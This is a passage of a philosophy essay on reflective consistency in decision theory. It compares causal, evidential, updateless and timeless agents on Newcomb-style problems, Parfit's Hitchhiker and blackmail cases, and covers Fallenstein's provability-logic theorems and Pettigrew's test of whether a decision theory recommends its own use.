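She values son of CDT $1,000 more than the algorithm that always takes one box, although people who run the one-box algorithm earn $799,000 more on average. If she foresees her own choices, she sets p at 0.1, and her values for the first two algorithms match the average earnings of people who run them. She expects $1,000,000 from the third because she keeps p at 0.1 even when she imagines being someone whom the first Predictor would probably have expected to take one box.

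The result is similar when she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a selfish copy of herself. According to Arbital, she will want her later self to cooperate if the copy was made after 7 a.m. and to defect if it was made earlier. This holds even if the earlier copy also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and does so in the same way, in which case the two run identical algorithms and both defect.

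Her choice depends on whether the rewrite can influence the information behind a prediction, regardless of when the prediction is made. If the second Predictor worked at 8 a.m. from a copy of the 6 a.m. scan, she would take both of its boxes too. The same limit applies to the blackmailed agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, since the researcher already has a copy of its original code.

In 2010, Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim about the rewrite. He wrote that a causal agent who made a fully general resolution about such problems would transform herself "wholly" into an agent who always makes the decision that is best for the type of person who would make it. This is true only for predictions that her resolution can still influence, a restriction that Arbital's later account adds.

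The account also assumes that other people respond only to what she decides. Yudkowsky himself observes that a causal agent with no attachment to her algorithm would become an alphabetiser if she expected to be paid enough for it. Arbital says only that logical decision theorists think, in general, that the rewritten algorithm turns out as described.

Arbital describes the rule she arrives at as suspiciously complicated, and compares it to a principle of belief that tells people to weigh the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, where they should believe whatever he says. The comparison is a little unfair, because 7 a.m. is when the causal agent could first change her algorithm, while nothing singles out Fred. But the rule still refers to 7 a.m. after she has made the change, when the time no longer has that significance.

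Arbital's *Son of CDT* calls the moment of creation one of "magical significance" to the new agent. Any further agents she builds, however much later, will also treat 7 a.m. as the dividing line. If an ordinary causal agent reconsidered her algorithm at 8.30, after the second scan, she would think it too late to influence either Predictor and would want to take all four boxes. The rewritten agent would still leave the second Predictor's $1,000 behind, because she treats anything that depends on her decisions as under her control if it came about through the rewrite. She would still take both of the first Predictor's boxes, because its scan came before the rewrite.

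A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, dxu, concludes that a causal agent has no real way to fix itself because it was "born with too dumb of a prior" for self-modification to help. A causal theorist would reject this criticism, since in her view the agent has made every improvement that was still possible at 7 a.m.

Arbital contrasts son of CDT with updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if she controlled everything logically correlated with her choice, no matter when the correlation arose. Such an agent takes one box from each Predictor. Both algorithms seem to be reflectively consistent. At 7.30, an updateless agent would refuse to switch to son of CDT, because she would expect to lose $799,000. An agent running son of CDT would refuse the opposite switch, because she would expect it to cost her $1,000.

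## Which decision problems can count against an algorithm

An agent can be content with a bad algorithm, and she can also have good reason to replace a good one. Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers the mother of a three-year-old girl two boxes, box A with $1,000 and box B with $2,000. It will kill the girl unless the mother chooses by taking the box that comes first alphabetically.

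Taking box A to save her daughter would be choosing by consequences, and the superintelligence can read her thoughts, so this wouldn't satisfy it. A human mother might be unable to comply, because people can't stop themselves from considering consequences. But suppose she is an artificial agent who maximises expected utility and can edit her own code. She can add an exception for the hour when she expects the offer, so that she takes the alphabetically first box without calculating anything. The exception costs her $1,000 and saves her daughter.

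She preferred a different algorithm to her own, so she was reflectively inconsistent on this problem. Yudkowsky does not count this against maximising expected utility, and he would think less of an algorithm that refused the rewrite. Anyone who criticises an algorithm for reflective inconsistency therefore has to say which problems count.

### A problem for every algorithm

The Alphabetical Box works equally well with a reward instead of a penalty, where the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A only if it expects the person to choose alphabetically. The Predictor could also reward or penalise any other method of choosing. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong essay by drnickbone, describes a problem called Discrimination. The Predictor offers the usual two boxes, but leaves the closed one empty if the person runs timeless decision theory (TDT) and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it.

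We can build a problem like this for any algorithm f. Suppose an inspector will look at people's algorithms at noon and pay $1,000 to anyone who runs f and $1,001,000 to anyone who doesn't. An agent who runs f learns this in time to switch to another algorithm, g, before noon. In the earlier notation, W(f, f) is $1,000 and W(f, g) is $1,001,000. She will want to switch if she ranks algorithms only by their outcomes and prefers more money to less. Both payments are certain, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The switch comes before the inspection, so causal and evidential agents agree about its value.

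Therefore, no algorithm that ranks algorithms only by outcomes is consistent on every problem. This doesn't apply to the alphabetiser, who ranks algorithms by name, or to an agent who values her own algorithm above every possible payment. An agent who runs g has no reason to switch under this inspector, but another inspector could penalise g. A single inspector could even make every outcome-ranking agent want to switch, by paying only those who had changed their algorithm since that morning.

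### Decisions and actions

Yudkowsky calls a problem "fair" if he would count an agent's poor performance on it against her rationality. He requires that she do worse than others systematically, not just through bad luck, and that she foresee this. These conditions are not enough. In the chewing gum case, people with the dangerous gene who chew gum die more often than people without it who abstain, and they can know this in advance. Although they may wish they had different genes, they have no reason to want a different algorithm.

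He therefore looks at the mechanism that produces the payoffs. A problem is decision-determined if no step of the mechanism uses any fact about the agent except what she decides or would decide. Her genes, age and way of reasoning can then affect the outcome only by affecting her decision. A problem is action-determined if the only facts about her that the mechanism uses are the acts she has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not the other way round.

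The mechanism of Newcomb's Problem has two steps:

1. At 7 a.m., the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the person would take only that box.
2. At 8 a.m., she gets the contents of whatever she takes.

The first step depends on what she would do an hour later, while the second depends on her act. Newcomb's Problem is therefore decision-determined but not action-determined. It remains decision-determined if the Predictor makes random errors 10% of the time, as long as its error rate doesn't depend on which algorithm people use.

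In a footnote to his original version, Nozick included a rule that the Predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the person to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who took one box because a coin came up heads would get nothing, while someone who reasoned her way to the same choice would get the million. Yudkowsky concludes that this version is not decision-determined, and drops the rule by assuming the Predictor can also foresee coin tosses. If we instead listed "toss a coin" as a third option, the rule would depend on which option the Predictor expects the person to choose. Whether a problem is decision-determined can therefore depend on how we list the options.

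We also can't identify a decision-determined problem from a record of people's choices and outcomes. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with genotype X ill for a month and people with genotype Y ill for a day, but by coincidence nobody with genotype Y has ever taken it. Everyone who took vaccine B was therefore ill for a month, and the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. Someone with genotype Y who knows all this would be foolish to choose vaccine A, even though everyone who chose it before her did better than everyone who chose B.

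The record is also misleading in Newcomb's Soda, where the people who chose chocolate did better only because of what they had drunk. The problem is action-determined, because nothing in its mechanism depends on a choice the subject has yet to make. An evidential agent who considers the problem beforehand wishes for an algorithm that takes vanilla, so she is reflectively inconsistent even on the narrower class of problems.

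### Causal agents and Gloria

A causal agent is reflectively consistent on action-determined problems. In these problems, an algorithm can affect her outcome only through the acts it selects, so she values each algorithm exactly as much as those acts. She already takes the best act, so no other algorithm can be worth more to her, and she has no reason to pay for a precommitment. According to Yudkowsky, no agent can systematically do better than she does on these problems.

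Each decision-determined problem has a map F from decisions to outcomes, or to probabilities of outcomes, that is the same for everyone. For these problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows F and makes the decision d that gives F(d) the highest expected utility. If two decisions tie, she takes the alphabetically first.

In Newcomb's Problem, the map F assigns a higher average payoff to taking one box than to taking both, so Gloria takes one. A causal agent would also use F on Monday to choose an algorithm, but Gloria still uses it on Tuesday when she chooses between one box and both.

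Gloria is reflectively consistent for a simple reason. If she ran another algorithm g on a problem P, she would get F(g(P)). Her own algorithm already selects the decision with the best value of F, so g can at most equal it:

W(Gloria, g) = expected utility of F(g(P)) ≤ W(Gloria, Gloria).

If both have time to prepare, a causal agent who can bind herself will do as well as Gloria in Newcomb's Problem. Gloria does better if neither hears of the problem until the Predictor has gone. The causal agent then takes both boxes because she thinks it is too late to influence what is in the closed one, while Gloria takes only the closed box, as the Predictor expected.

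Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent called Randy who watches Gloria take only one box and tells her that she could be $1,000 richer. Randy may suppose that she mistakenly believes her act will fill the box, since he would need that belief to take only one box himself. But Gloria need not believe this. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and selects the decision with the highest payoff.

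Yudkowsky explains Randy's losses in Newcomb's Problem by comparing them to a choice between two buttons. A brown button pays Randy $1,000 and an orange one pays $10,000, but pressing the orange button also cancels an upcoming deposit of $1,000,000. If Randy does not consider the deposit, he will press the orange button and lose the $1,000,000. In Newcomb's Problem, he likewise does not consider that the prediction depends on what he would decide. Randy could reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because taking the second box does not empty the first the way pressing the orange button cancels the deposit.

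Gloria's success also depends on her being given the map F. An ordinary agent must work out the map from evidence, which can mislead, as the vaccine case shows. The agent must also know that the Predictor's forecast varies with the agent's decision, while the gene in the gum case does not. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which of these connections should matter to a choice, and F already settles that question for Gloria. At this stage, Yudkowsky claims that we can construct Gloria and that causal agents who expect decision-determined problems would want to be like her, but not that she is rational.

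### Do predictors reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper instead took the moral of Newcomb's Problem to be that irrational people will do well if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality. On this view, causal agents' poverty is the Predictor's fault, not their own.

Yudkowsky answers by describing a Predictor that really is prejudiced. Suppose some agents, called Q-agents, follow a theory on which they take one box in Newcomb's Problem. At 7 a.m. this Predictor checks whether the person in front of it is a Q-agent, and it leaves the closed box empty if she is and fills it if she isn't. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, so even a Q-agent takes both boxes. Arbital has a similar example, in which a being called Omicron hits causal agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Newcomb's Predictor has no such prejudice, since even an agent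 that picks the alphabetically first option gets the million if that option is taking one box.

This reply shows that the Predictor's payments don't depend on the method people use to decide, but a causal theorist can object to any payment for predicted decisions. She may say that the purpose of deciding is to bring about good effects by acting. If a being paid people to believe that the sky is green, we would learn nothing from their wealth about how to form beliefs. In her view, paying people for decisions they have not yet made is just as irrelevant to how they should decide.

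Yudkowsky replies with a case from Parfit in which someone responds to a predicted decision for ordinary reasons. Parfit's car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver nearby will take him home if he can promise a reward. He can pay only once he is home, when paying will no longer benefit him. He never does what is worse for him and can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him.

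In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and he wants $100 for it. He wants the $80 profit, which he can make only by picking up people who will pay. He has no interest in rewarding virtue or punishing rationality.

The driver does not have to be a perfect judge of character. In Arbital's figures, the traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver wants $1,000. If he is right about 90% of people, those who would pay can expect 0.9 × 999,000 = $899,100, and those who would refuse can expect 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000. But both causal and evidential agents refuse once they reach town. The evidential agent already knows that she is safe, so by refusing she would learn only that the driver had misjudged her.

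Yudkowsky argues that the causal calculation is inaccurate if the agent's chance of rescue depends even slightly on what she would do. If being willing to pay raised that chance by only one in ten thousand, the causal agent would ignore a benefit worth $100. If about half of all travellers get a lift anyway, being willing to pay has an expected cost of about $500, more than the benefit, so Gloria would refuse too. But when an agent has to choose an amount, such as how much to invest, even a small error will usually change her answer.

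Causal agents can handle many such cases without changing their theory. They pay the driver if they expect later drivers to hear about it, since paying then earns them a reputation. A causal agent who expects a second round of Newcomb's Problem will take one box in the first if this raises the probability of a full box next time by more than 0.1 percentage points. Arbital also considers the objection that the driver is only reading the traveller's face, which an ideal causal agent could control. It answers that real people lack this control, so their expressions depend on what they will do in town.

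Parfit's Hitchhiker therefore answers the complaint that such problems are artificial, but it does not show that the traveller should pay when she gets to town. Parfit says it would have been better for him to be trustworthy, and Joyce's Rachel could say the same without giving up her theory.

The case also exposes a difficulty in Yudkowsky's definition. He lets the mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. But a traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert never has to decide whether to pay in town, and someone who finds the transparent box empty never has to decide what to do with a full one. Read strictly, the 2010 definition excludes both problems. Arbital uses a wider class, in which outcomes may depend on how a person would behave in any situation, including one that never arises. To handle this class, Gloria has to choose a policy, a rule that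 assigns an act to each thing she might observe.

### Two kinds of blackmail

Someone who can predict an agent may also use the predictions to take its money. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this that counts against evidential decision theory. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. He sends a letter asking for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. He explains this rule in the letter but doesn't reveal which case is true.

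An evidential agent that gets the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Now suppose it chooses a policy before the researcher investigates. With a policy of paying, it loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, an average of $100.2 million. With a policy of refusing, it loses only the $150 million in the rare case of a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. It would therefore wish for an algorithm that refuses.

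A causal agent refuses in any case, since paying can't prevent a scandal. But it pays the blackmailer with the computer virus, because paying costs less than refusing once the virus has been released. An agent that would refuse never faces this choice. In the simpler version, the blackmailer reads the agent's current code instead of an old copy, so a causal agent with enough warning would rewrite itself to refuse.

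| Problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Gloria, choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate | Vanilla |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in town | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Letter about the scandal | Refuses to pay | Pays | Refuses to pay |
| Virus already released | Pays | Pays | Would refuse, so never faces it |

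### Simulated agents

The results so far suggest that Gloria's algorithm, or one very like it, is consistent on every problem whose payoffs depend only on decisions. drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two problems that cast doubt on this.

In the first, the Predictor offers the usual boxes and says that it has already simulated an agent running timeless decision theory on this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both. A timeless agent reasons that the simulated agent decides as she does, so she takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent, or any other agent who can follow this reasoning, infers that the closed box is full and takes both, for $1,001,000. If the open box held almost $1,000,000, these other agents could win nearly twice as much as the timeless agent.

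In the second problem, there are ten numbered boxes and each person may take one. The Predictor has simulated a timeless agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the one with the lowest number. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 10%, so a timeless agent's best plan is to choose at random with equal probabilities. This puts the money in box 1 and gives her a 10% chance of finding it. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a hundred boxes, the timeless agent's chance would fall to 1%.

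Both problems seem to meet Yudkowsky's condition. In the first, once the simulation has taken one box, anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. The setup refers to timeless decision theory, but the payoff for each choice doesn't depend on whether the person choosing uses it.

One commenter replied that these are disguised versions of Discrimination, because the contents of the closed box depend on the agent's choice only if she is a timeless agent. If we made an irrelevant change to her algorithm so that it no longer matched the simulated one, she could take both boxes and win. Another commenter pointed out that other kinds of agent know they are not in the simulation, while a timeless agent can't tell whether she is. These replies identify an unfairness but don't show that the problems break Yudkowsky's rule. As drnickbone and several commenters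 recognised, his definition would need a further restriction to exclude them.

Another suggestion is to let timeless agents tell themselves apart. Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program, except for a comment giving its owner's name. If the Predictor reveals that it simulated Alice's program, Alice must take one box but Bob can take both. They can still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each sees a partner who differs only in name, so their situations are the same. Telling themselves apart doesn't help Alice, though, or Bob if the Predictor reveals only that the simulated agent used their theory. drnickbone notes that for every variant of the theory, there is a problem in which the Predictor simulates exactly that variant.

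Another commenter changed the problem so that it no longer singles out one theory. The Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a timeless one. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets an average of 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000. A timeless agent takes one box and averages $500,000. Yet the timeless agent can't do better by imitating the causal agent, because both simulations would then take two boxes and she would get $1,000. If causal agents imitated her, everyone would get $1,000,000.

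An agent can therefore do worse than other agents without having a reason to change. In drnickbone's first problem, whether a timeless agent has such a reason depends on where the simulation begins. If the Predictor always simulates an unmodified timeless agent already facing the boxes, a timeless agent who hears of the problem beforehand can gain an extra $1,000 by rewriting herself to take both. If the simulated agent also has an earlier chance to rewrite herself and does the same, the Predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the real agent ends up with $999,000 less than if she had not rewritten herself.

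### What one can prove about fair problems

Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about a precisely defined class of problems and theories. The theorem uses provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. The formula □φ means that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves φ.

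The definitions treat problems and theories as lists of formulas:

- A decision problem P has one formula for each outcome, ranked from best to worst. The formulas state which outcome occurs given the option a that the agent takes, and the logic proves that exactly one of them is true.
- A decision theory T has one formula for each option. These formulas may refer to outcomes only inside □, so the theory can use what Peano arithmetic proves about the problem but can't look up the outcome directly.
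- A problem is extensional if (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)), which means that two agents who take the same option get the same outcome. It is provably extensional if the logic proves this.

A problem may refer to what an agent does while the agent's theory refers to that problem. Because the theory does so only inside □, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that each pair of theory and problem has a definite choice and outcome.

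For any theory T, we can define a problem in which an agent gets the second-best outcome if she takes b, the option T selects in that problem, and the best outcome if she takes anything else. This problem is provably extensional, since everyone who takes the same option gets the same outcome. But an agent who follows T takes b and gets the second-best outcome, while one who follows a trivial theory that always selects some other option gets the best. So no theory of this kind is optimal on every provably extensional problem. Fallenstein calls such problems "evil".

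The same construction limits what Gloria can know. Suppose there are two buttons, and everyone gets $5 for pressing the one that Gloria would press and $10 for pressing the other. If we tell her that the left button pays $10, she presses it and gets $5, and the same happens if we name the right button. Whichever button we say pays $10, our statement becomes false when she acts on it. This isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, because he claims only that Gloria is optimal when she fully knows the problem, but it is a decision-determined problem that she can't fully know.

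Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result, about a version of updateless decision theory called modal UDT. As *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains, an agent of this type starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some option leads to it. If she finds one, she takes that option. Otherwise she tries the next-best outcome, and so on. If she finds no proof for any outcome, she takes a default option.

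The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement that, when added to her axioms, gets her the best outcome available to any agent. The statement lists the outcome of each option. With this list, she can prove that the best option leads to the best outcome, so she will find that proof unless an earlier one stops her search. Since her axioms are true, any outcome she proves for the option she takes is the one it leads to. The list plays the same role as the map F that Yudkowsky gave to Gloria.

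The two theorems are compatible because they differ in whether the theory or the problem is fixed first. Someone can design an evil problem for any theory we fix in advance. When the problem is fixed first, we can strengthen modal UDT until it does as well as possible on that problem, but the result is a new theory with an evil problem of its own.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that the agent doesn't need the full list. On any provably extensional problem, she does at least as well as a rival theory if her axioms let her prove which option the rival takes and what outcome it gets. A comment below the proof adds that she doesn't need an axiom tailored to the problem, because a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic will do. Modal UDT therefore falls short on evil problems because it can't prove enough, and for each such problem, a stronger version of the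 same theory can fix this.

These theorems are about performance, so they don't show when an agent will prefer another algorithm. An agent who can't prove what her options lead to may also be unable to prove that another algorithm would do better. She can then fail on her evil problem without finding a reason to switch.

They also leave out some natural problems in which more than behaviour matters. Arbital mentions programs that cooperate only with partners they can prove will cooperate. Two partners may both cooperate, but such a program will treat them differently if it can prove this of only one. An agent could then gain by switching to an algorithm that makes the same decisions but is easier to check.

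## Whether a correct decision theory must recommend itself

No theory of the kind Fallenstein studied does best on every problem, but under Pettigrew's test, a correct theory only has to permit its own use.

Pettigrew first described this test in a July 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*, and applied it to more theories in his 2023 draft. Pettigrew and colleagues published a revised version in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025 that softens the draft's verdict on some theories.

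### Why Pettigrew judges each theory by its own standard

Philosophers often criticize a decision theory by describing a series of choices in which its followers are sure to end up with less than they could have had. One example is Maximin, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a follower of Maximin can choose between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. She takes the certain 1. She is then offered another certain 1 or a gamble that yields 3 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. She takes the certain 1 again and ends up with 2, although the two gambles together would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

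Pettigrew thinks this proves little, because a rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. *Lecture 4*, a handout (Pettigrew 2025), gives an example. A very risk-averse woman gets two offers to bet on an evenly matched tennis match, and each bet would win her £2 or lose her £1. Half the time the two bets are on opposite players, so accepting both would earn her a certain £1. The other half of the time they are on the same player, so accepting both would win her £4 or lose her £2. If she can't tell which case she is in when she gets the first offer, declining every bet is best by her own attitude to risk. She sometimes misses a certain £1, but she prefers that to risking the possible losses.

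A critic needs a decision theory to judge whether good results in some situations outweigh bad results in others. Using a rival theory for this begs the question. Even a simple average over all possible problems would favour expected utility theory, because an average is a kind of expected utility. Pettigrew therefore uses each theory to weigh its own results.

### Expected utility theory

In the draft's higher-level problem, a person chooses between decision theories, knowing that she will then face two options whose outcomes depend on which of two states the world is in. Pettigrew writes this later choice as (a, b; c, d), where one option has utility a in the first state and b in the second, and the other has utility c in the first and d in the second. All four numbers lie between 0, the worst possible utility, and 1, the best.

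She doesn't know which of these problems she will face, which state the world is in, or which option she would take if her theory permitted both, but she has probabilities for all three. A theory's utility is the utility of the option it leads her to take. For example, a theory that selects the first option in (0.9, 0.3; 0, 1) has utility 0.9 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. Pettigrew also assumes that learning which problem she faces would not change her probabilities for the states.

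Expected utility theory passes the test under these assumptions. In each problem D, it selects an option with the highest expected utility, so no rival theory T can select one with more. The expected utility of using a theory is the average of its results over all the problems, weighted by their probabilities μ(D). An average of the highest available values can't be lower than the average of any other available values:

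Σ μ(D) × E[EU(D)] ≥ Σ μ(D) × E[T(D)]

where EU(D) and T(D) are the options the two theories select, and E is expected utility. If there are infinitely many possible problems, an integral replaces the sum.

We can check this with another example from the handout. A woman will be offered a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins. The price, £t, is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £10. She gives the player a probability p of winning and cares only about expected money, but she must let someone else decide for her. If he maximises expected money using a probability q, he will buy the bet whenever t is below 10q. She values each purchase at 10p − t pounds, so her expected gain from letting him decide is 10pq − 5q² pounds.

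This amount is highest when q equals p. If she thinks the player has a one-in-three chance, she expects about £0.56 from someone who agrees with her and about £0.42 from someone who thinks the match is even. She would most like to hand the decision to someone who uses both her theory and her probability.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. To value an option, a person lists its possible outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility over the previous outcome, multiplied by r(x), where x is her probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the result is expected utility.

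Someone with the risk function r(x) = x² is risk-averse. Suppose she can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing. The coin toss has an expected utility of 1.5, but its risk-weighted value is 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she takes the certain unit.

*Self-recommending decision theories* shows how this theory can fail the test when there are only two decision problems. A person chooses between options A and B in one problem and between C and D in the other. She thinks the two states are equally likely.

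| Option | Utility in first state | Utility in second state | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

Her theory tells her to choose A over B and C over D. Now suppose she doesn't yet know which problem she will face, and thinks each is equally likely. Any plan then has four equally likely outcomes. The risk function turns the probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 into 9/16, 1/4 and 1/16, so the two plans have these values:

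- A and C: 3 + (9/16 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 13) = 4.875
- B and D: 2 + (9/16 × 5) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 1) = 5.125

She would therefore prefer a theory that selects B and D, even though she will choose A or C herself when the time comes.

The weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. When she is choosing between C and D, the 19 is the better of C's two outcomes and gets a weight of 1/4. When she plans ahead, she has only an even chance of facing this choice, so a weight of 1/8 would keep her plan consistent with her later choice. But at that point the 19 is the best of four outcomes and gets a weight of only 1/16. Expected utility theory avoids this problem because halving the probability of an outcome always halves its weight.

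The failure occurs across broad ranges of problems as well as in specially chosen pairs. Pettigrew calculated results for a person who gives the first state a probability of 0.3 and thinks all problems of the form (a, b; c, d) are equally likely. If her risk function is x², she would do better by her own standard with any exponent between 1.2 and 2. If it is the square root of x, which favours risky options, she would prefer any exponent between 0.5 and 1.1. That range includes 1, the exponent for ordinary expected utility theory, so she would rather use that theory than her own risk function. But for some distributions of the price of a bet, a person with the exponent 2 would prefer 2.1, which is further from risk neutrality.

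Pettigrew and colleagues give a more general argument against theories that permit the Allais preferences. A woman is leaving instructions for her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that he will have to choose between two investments for her. Safe pays £1 million. Risky pays £5 million unless a certain company goes bankrupt, in which case it pays nothing. She thinks the company has a one in eleven chance of going bankrupt.

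Suppose first that she will get £1 million if the choice doesn't arise. If she tells the broker to pick Safe, she is certain of £1 million. If she tells him to pick Risky, she has a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone with Allais preferences wants the certain million, so she tells him to pick Safe. Now suppose that she will get nothing if the choice doesn't arise. Safe gives her an 11% chance of £1 million and Risky gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, so she tells him to pick Risky.

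Her theory also has to rank Safe and Risky for when she faces them herself. Ranking Risky higher conflicts with the instruction she gives for the case where she would otherwise get £1 million, and ranking Safe higher conflicts with the one she gives for the case where she would otherwise get nothing. Ranking them equally doesn't avoid the conflict, because an extra £1 on Risky would then make her choose it, while she would presumably still tell the broker to pick Safe to be certain of £1 million.

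The same argument works against any theory that violates the independence principle. According to this principle, someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think evidence can be too thin to justify a single probability. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called a credal set, and have proposed several rules for making decisions with such a set. Under one rule, Γ-Maximin, the person finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option whose minimum is highest.

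Pettigrew and colleagues test this rule on a version of the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and a person faces one of two choices:

- £10 if the ball is red, or £10 if it is black plus a certain £1
- £10 if it is black or yellow, or £10 if it is red or yellow plus a certain £1

In the first choice, the bet on red is worth £3.33, while the bet on black might be worth only the extra £1, since there may be no black balls. In the second, the bet on black or yellow is worth £6.67, while the alternative might be worth only £4.33. Under Γ-Maximin, she should therefore turn down the extra £1 both times, as many people do.

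But suppose that she doesn't know which choice she will get and thinks each equally likely. The two bets she would choose together cover every colour once, so her plan is worth an average of £5 whatever ball comes out. The two bets she would turn down also cover every colour once, and each comes with £1, so a plan of taking those is worth an average of £6. Every function in her credal set gives the plans these values, so by Γ-Maximin's own standard she should not choose by Γ-Maximin.

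The handout calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it forbids every way of following it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids only some. Pettigrew explains the difference in terms of delegation. If someone's theory is strongly self-undermining, she would not be happy to let any of its users choose for her. If it is weakly self-undermining, she would be happy with some of its users but not others. Γ-Maximin is strongly self-undermining in the Ellsberg case.

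E-Admissibility is more permissive and allows an option if at least one function in the credal set ranks it best. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew concluded that this rule also undermines itself, because maximising expected utility with the middle probability has higher expected utility according to every function in the set. That comparison depends on how a person picks when the rule allows more than one option. In the published paper, he and his colleagues point out that she can avoid this result by always maximising expected utility with the same function from her set. E-Admissibility allows every choice she then makes. It also allows this way of choosing if she treats the decision problem she faces as independent of the state of the world.

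E-Admissibility forbids switching between probability functions. Suppose a person's credal set contains two probabilities for some event, 0.4 and 0.6. She is equally likely to get either of two offers. One is £10 for certain or £20 if the event doesn't happen, and the other is £10 for certain or £20 if it does. E-Admissibility allows her to take the certain £10 in either offer, because in each case it is the better choice under one of her two probabilities. But a plan to take it in both is worth £10, while she could expect £11 by gambling only against the event if its probability is 0.4, or only on the event if its probability is 0.6. The cautious plan isn't best under either probability, so E-Admissibility forbids it while allowing each of the choices in it. It forbids tossing a coin in each case for the same reason.

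The paper does not treat this as a refutation. A defender can say that someone with several probabilities should coordinate their choices, though this is an odd demand when they will only ever get one of the two offers. The paper also raises the question of how someone who coordinates this way differs from someone who adopts one of the probabilities the evidence allows.

Maximality, a still more permissive rule, forbids an option only if the same alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. It allows the cautious plan, because different alternatives beat that plan under the two probabilities. But if a person has precise probabilities spread over a wide enough range of problems, Maximality also forbids every plan except those that maximise expected utility under some single probability function.

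### Theories that pass too easily

Economists and mathematicians also developed rules, such as Maximin, for people who can't assign probabilities. Maximin passes Pettigrew's test, but without favoring itself over other theories. A person might face a problem of the form (0, b; 0, d), where both options have utility 0 in the first state. No theory can get her more than 0 there, so all theories have the same worst outcome. Maximin compares theories only by their worst outcomes, so it permits her to use any of them, including itself.

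A rule based only on the best outcome passes in much the same way, as does the Hurwicz criterion, which uses a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes.

Maximin also permits some plainly bad choices. For example, it allows either (0, 0.5) or (0, 1) when both are available, since both have a worst outcome of 0. Pettigrew therefore considers a stricter version, which also forbids an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in one. This version passes too. To fail, it would have to forbid itself because some rival theory was never worse and sometimes better. In some problem, the rival would then have to choose an option that was at least as good in every state as the stricter version's choice and better in one, but the stricter version would already have forbidden that choice.

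A theory that permits every option also passes the test, so Pettigrew uses it only to rule theories out. But a lenient theory can still fail. A rule called Global Dominance forbids an option only if the option's highest expected utility, across the probability functions in the credal set, is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. In the draft's calculations, Global Dominance still forbids its own use if the probability of the first state can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, at least for someone who picks arbitrarily among the options it permits.

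Risk-weighted theory and Γ-Maximin are further counterexamples to the law Yudkowsky rejects, that every algorithm prefers its own decisions. If that law held, every theory would pass the test of recommending itself, so the test could not count against these two.

### Whether the correct theory could forbid its own use

Pettigrew's main argument for the norm is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that are irrational.
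2. Suppose that it forbids its own use.
3. Then it is irrational to use it.
4. But it can't be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct.
5. So a theory that forbids its own use isn't correct.

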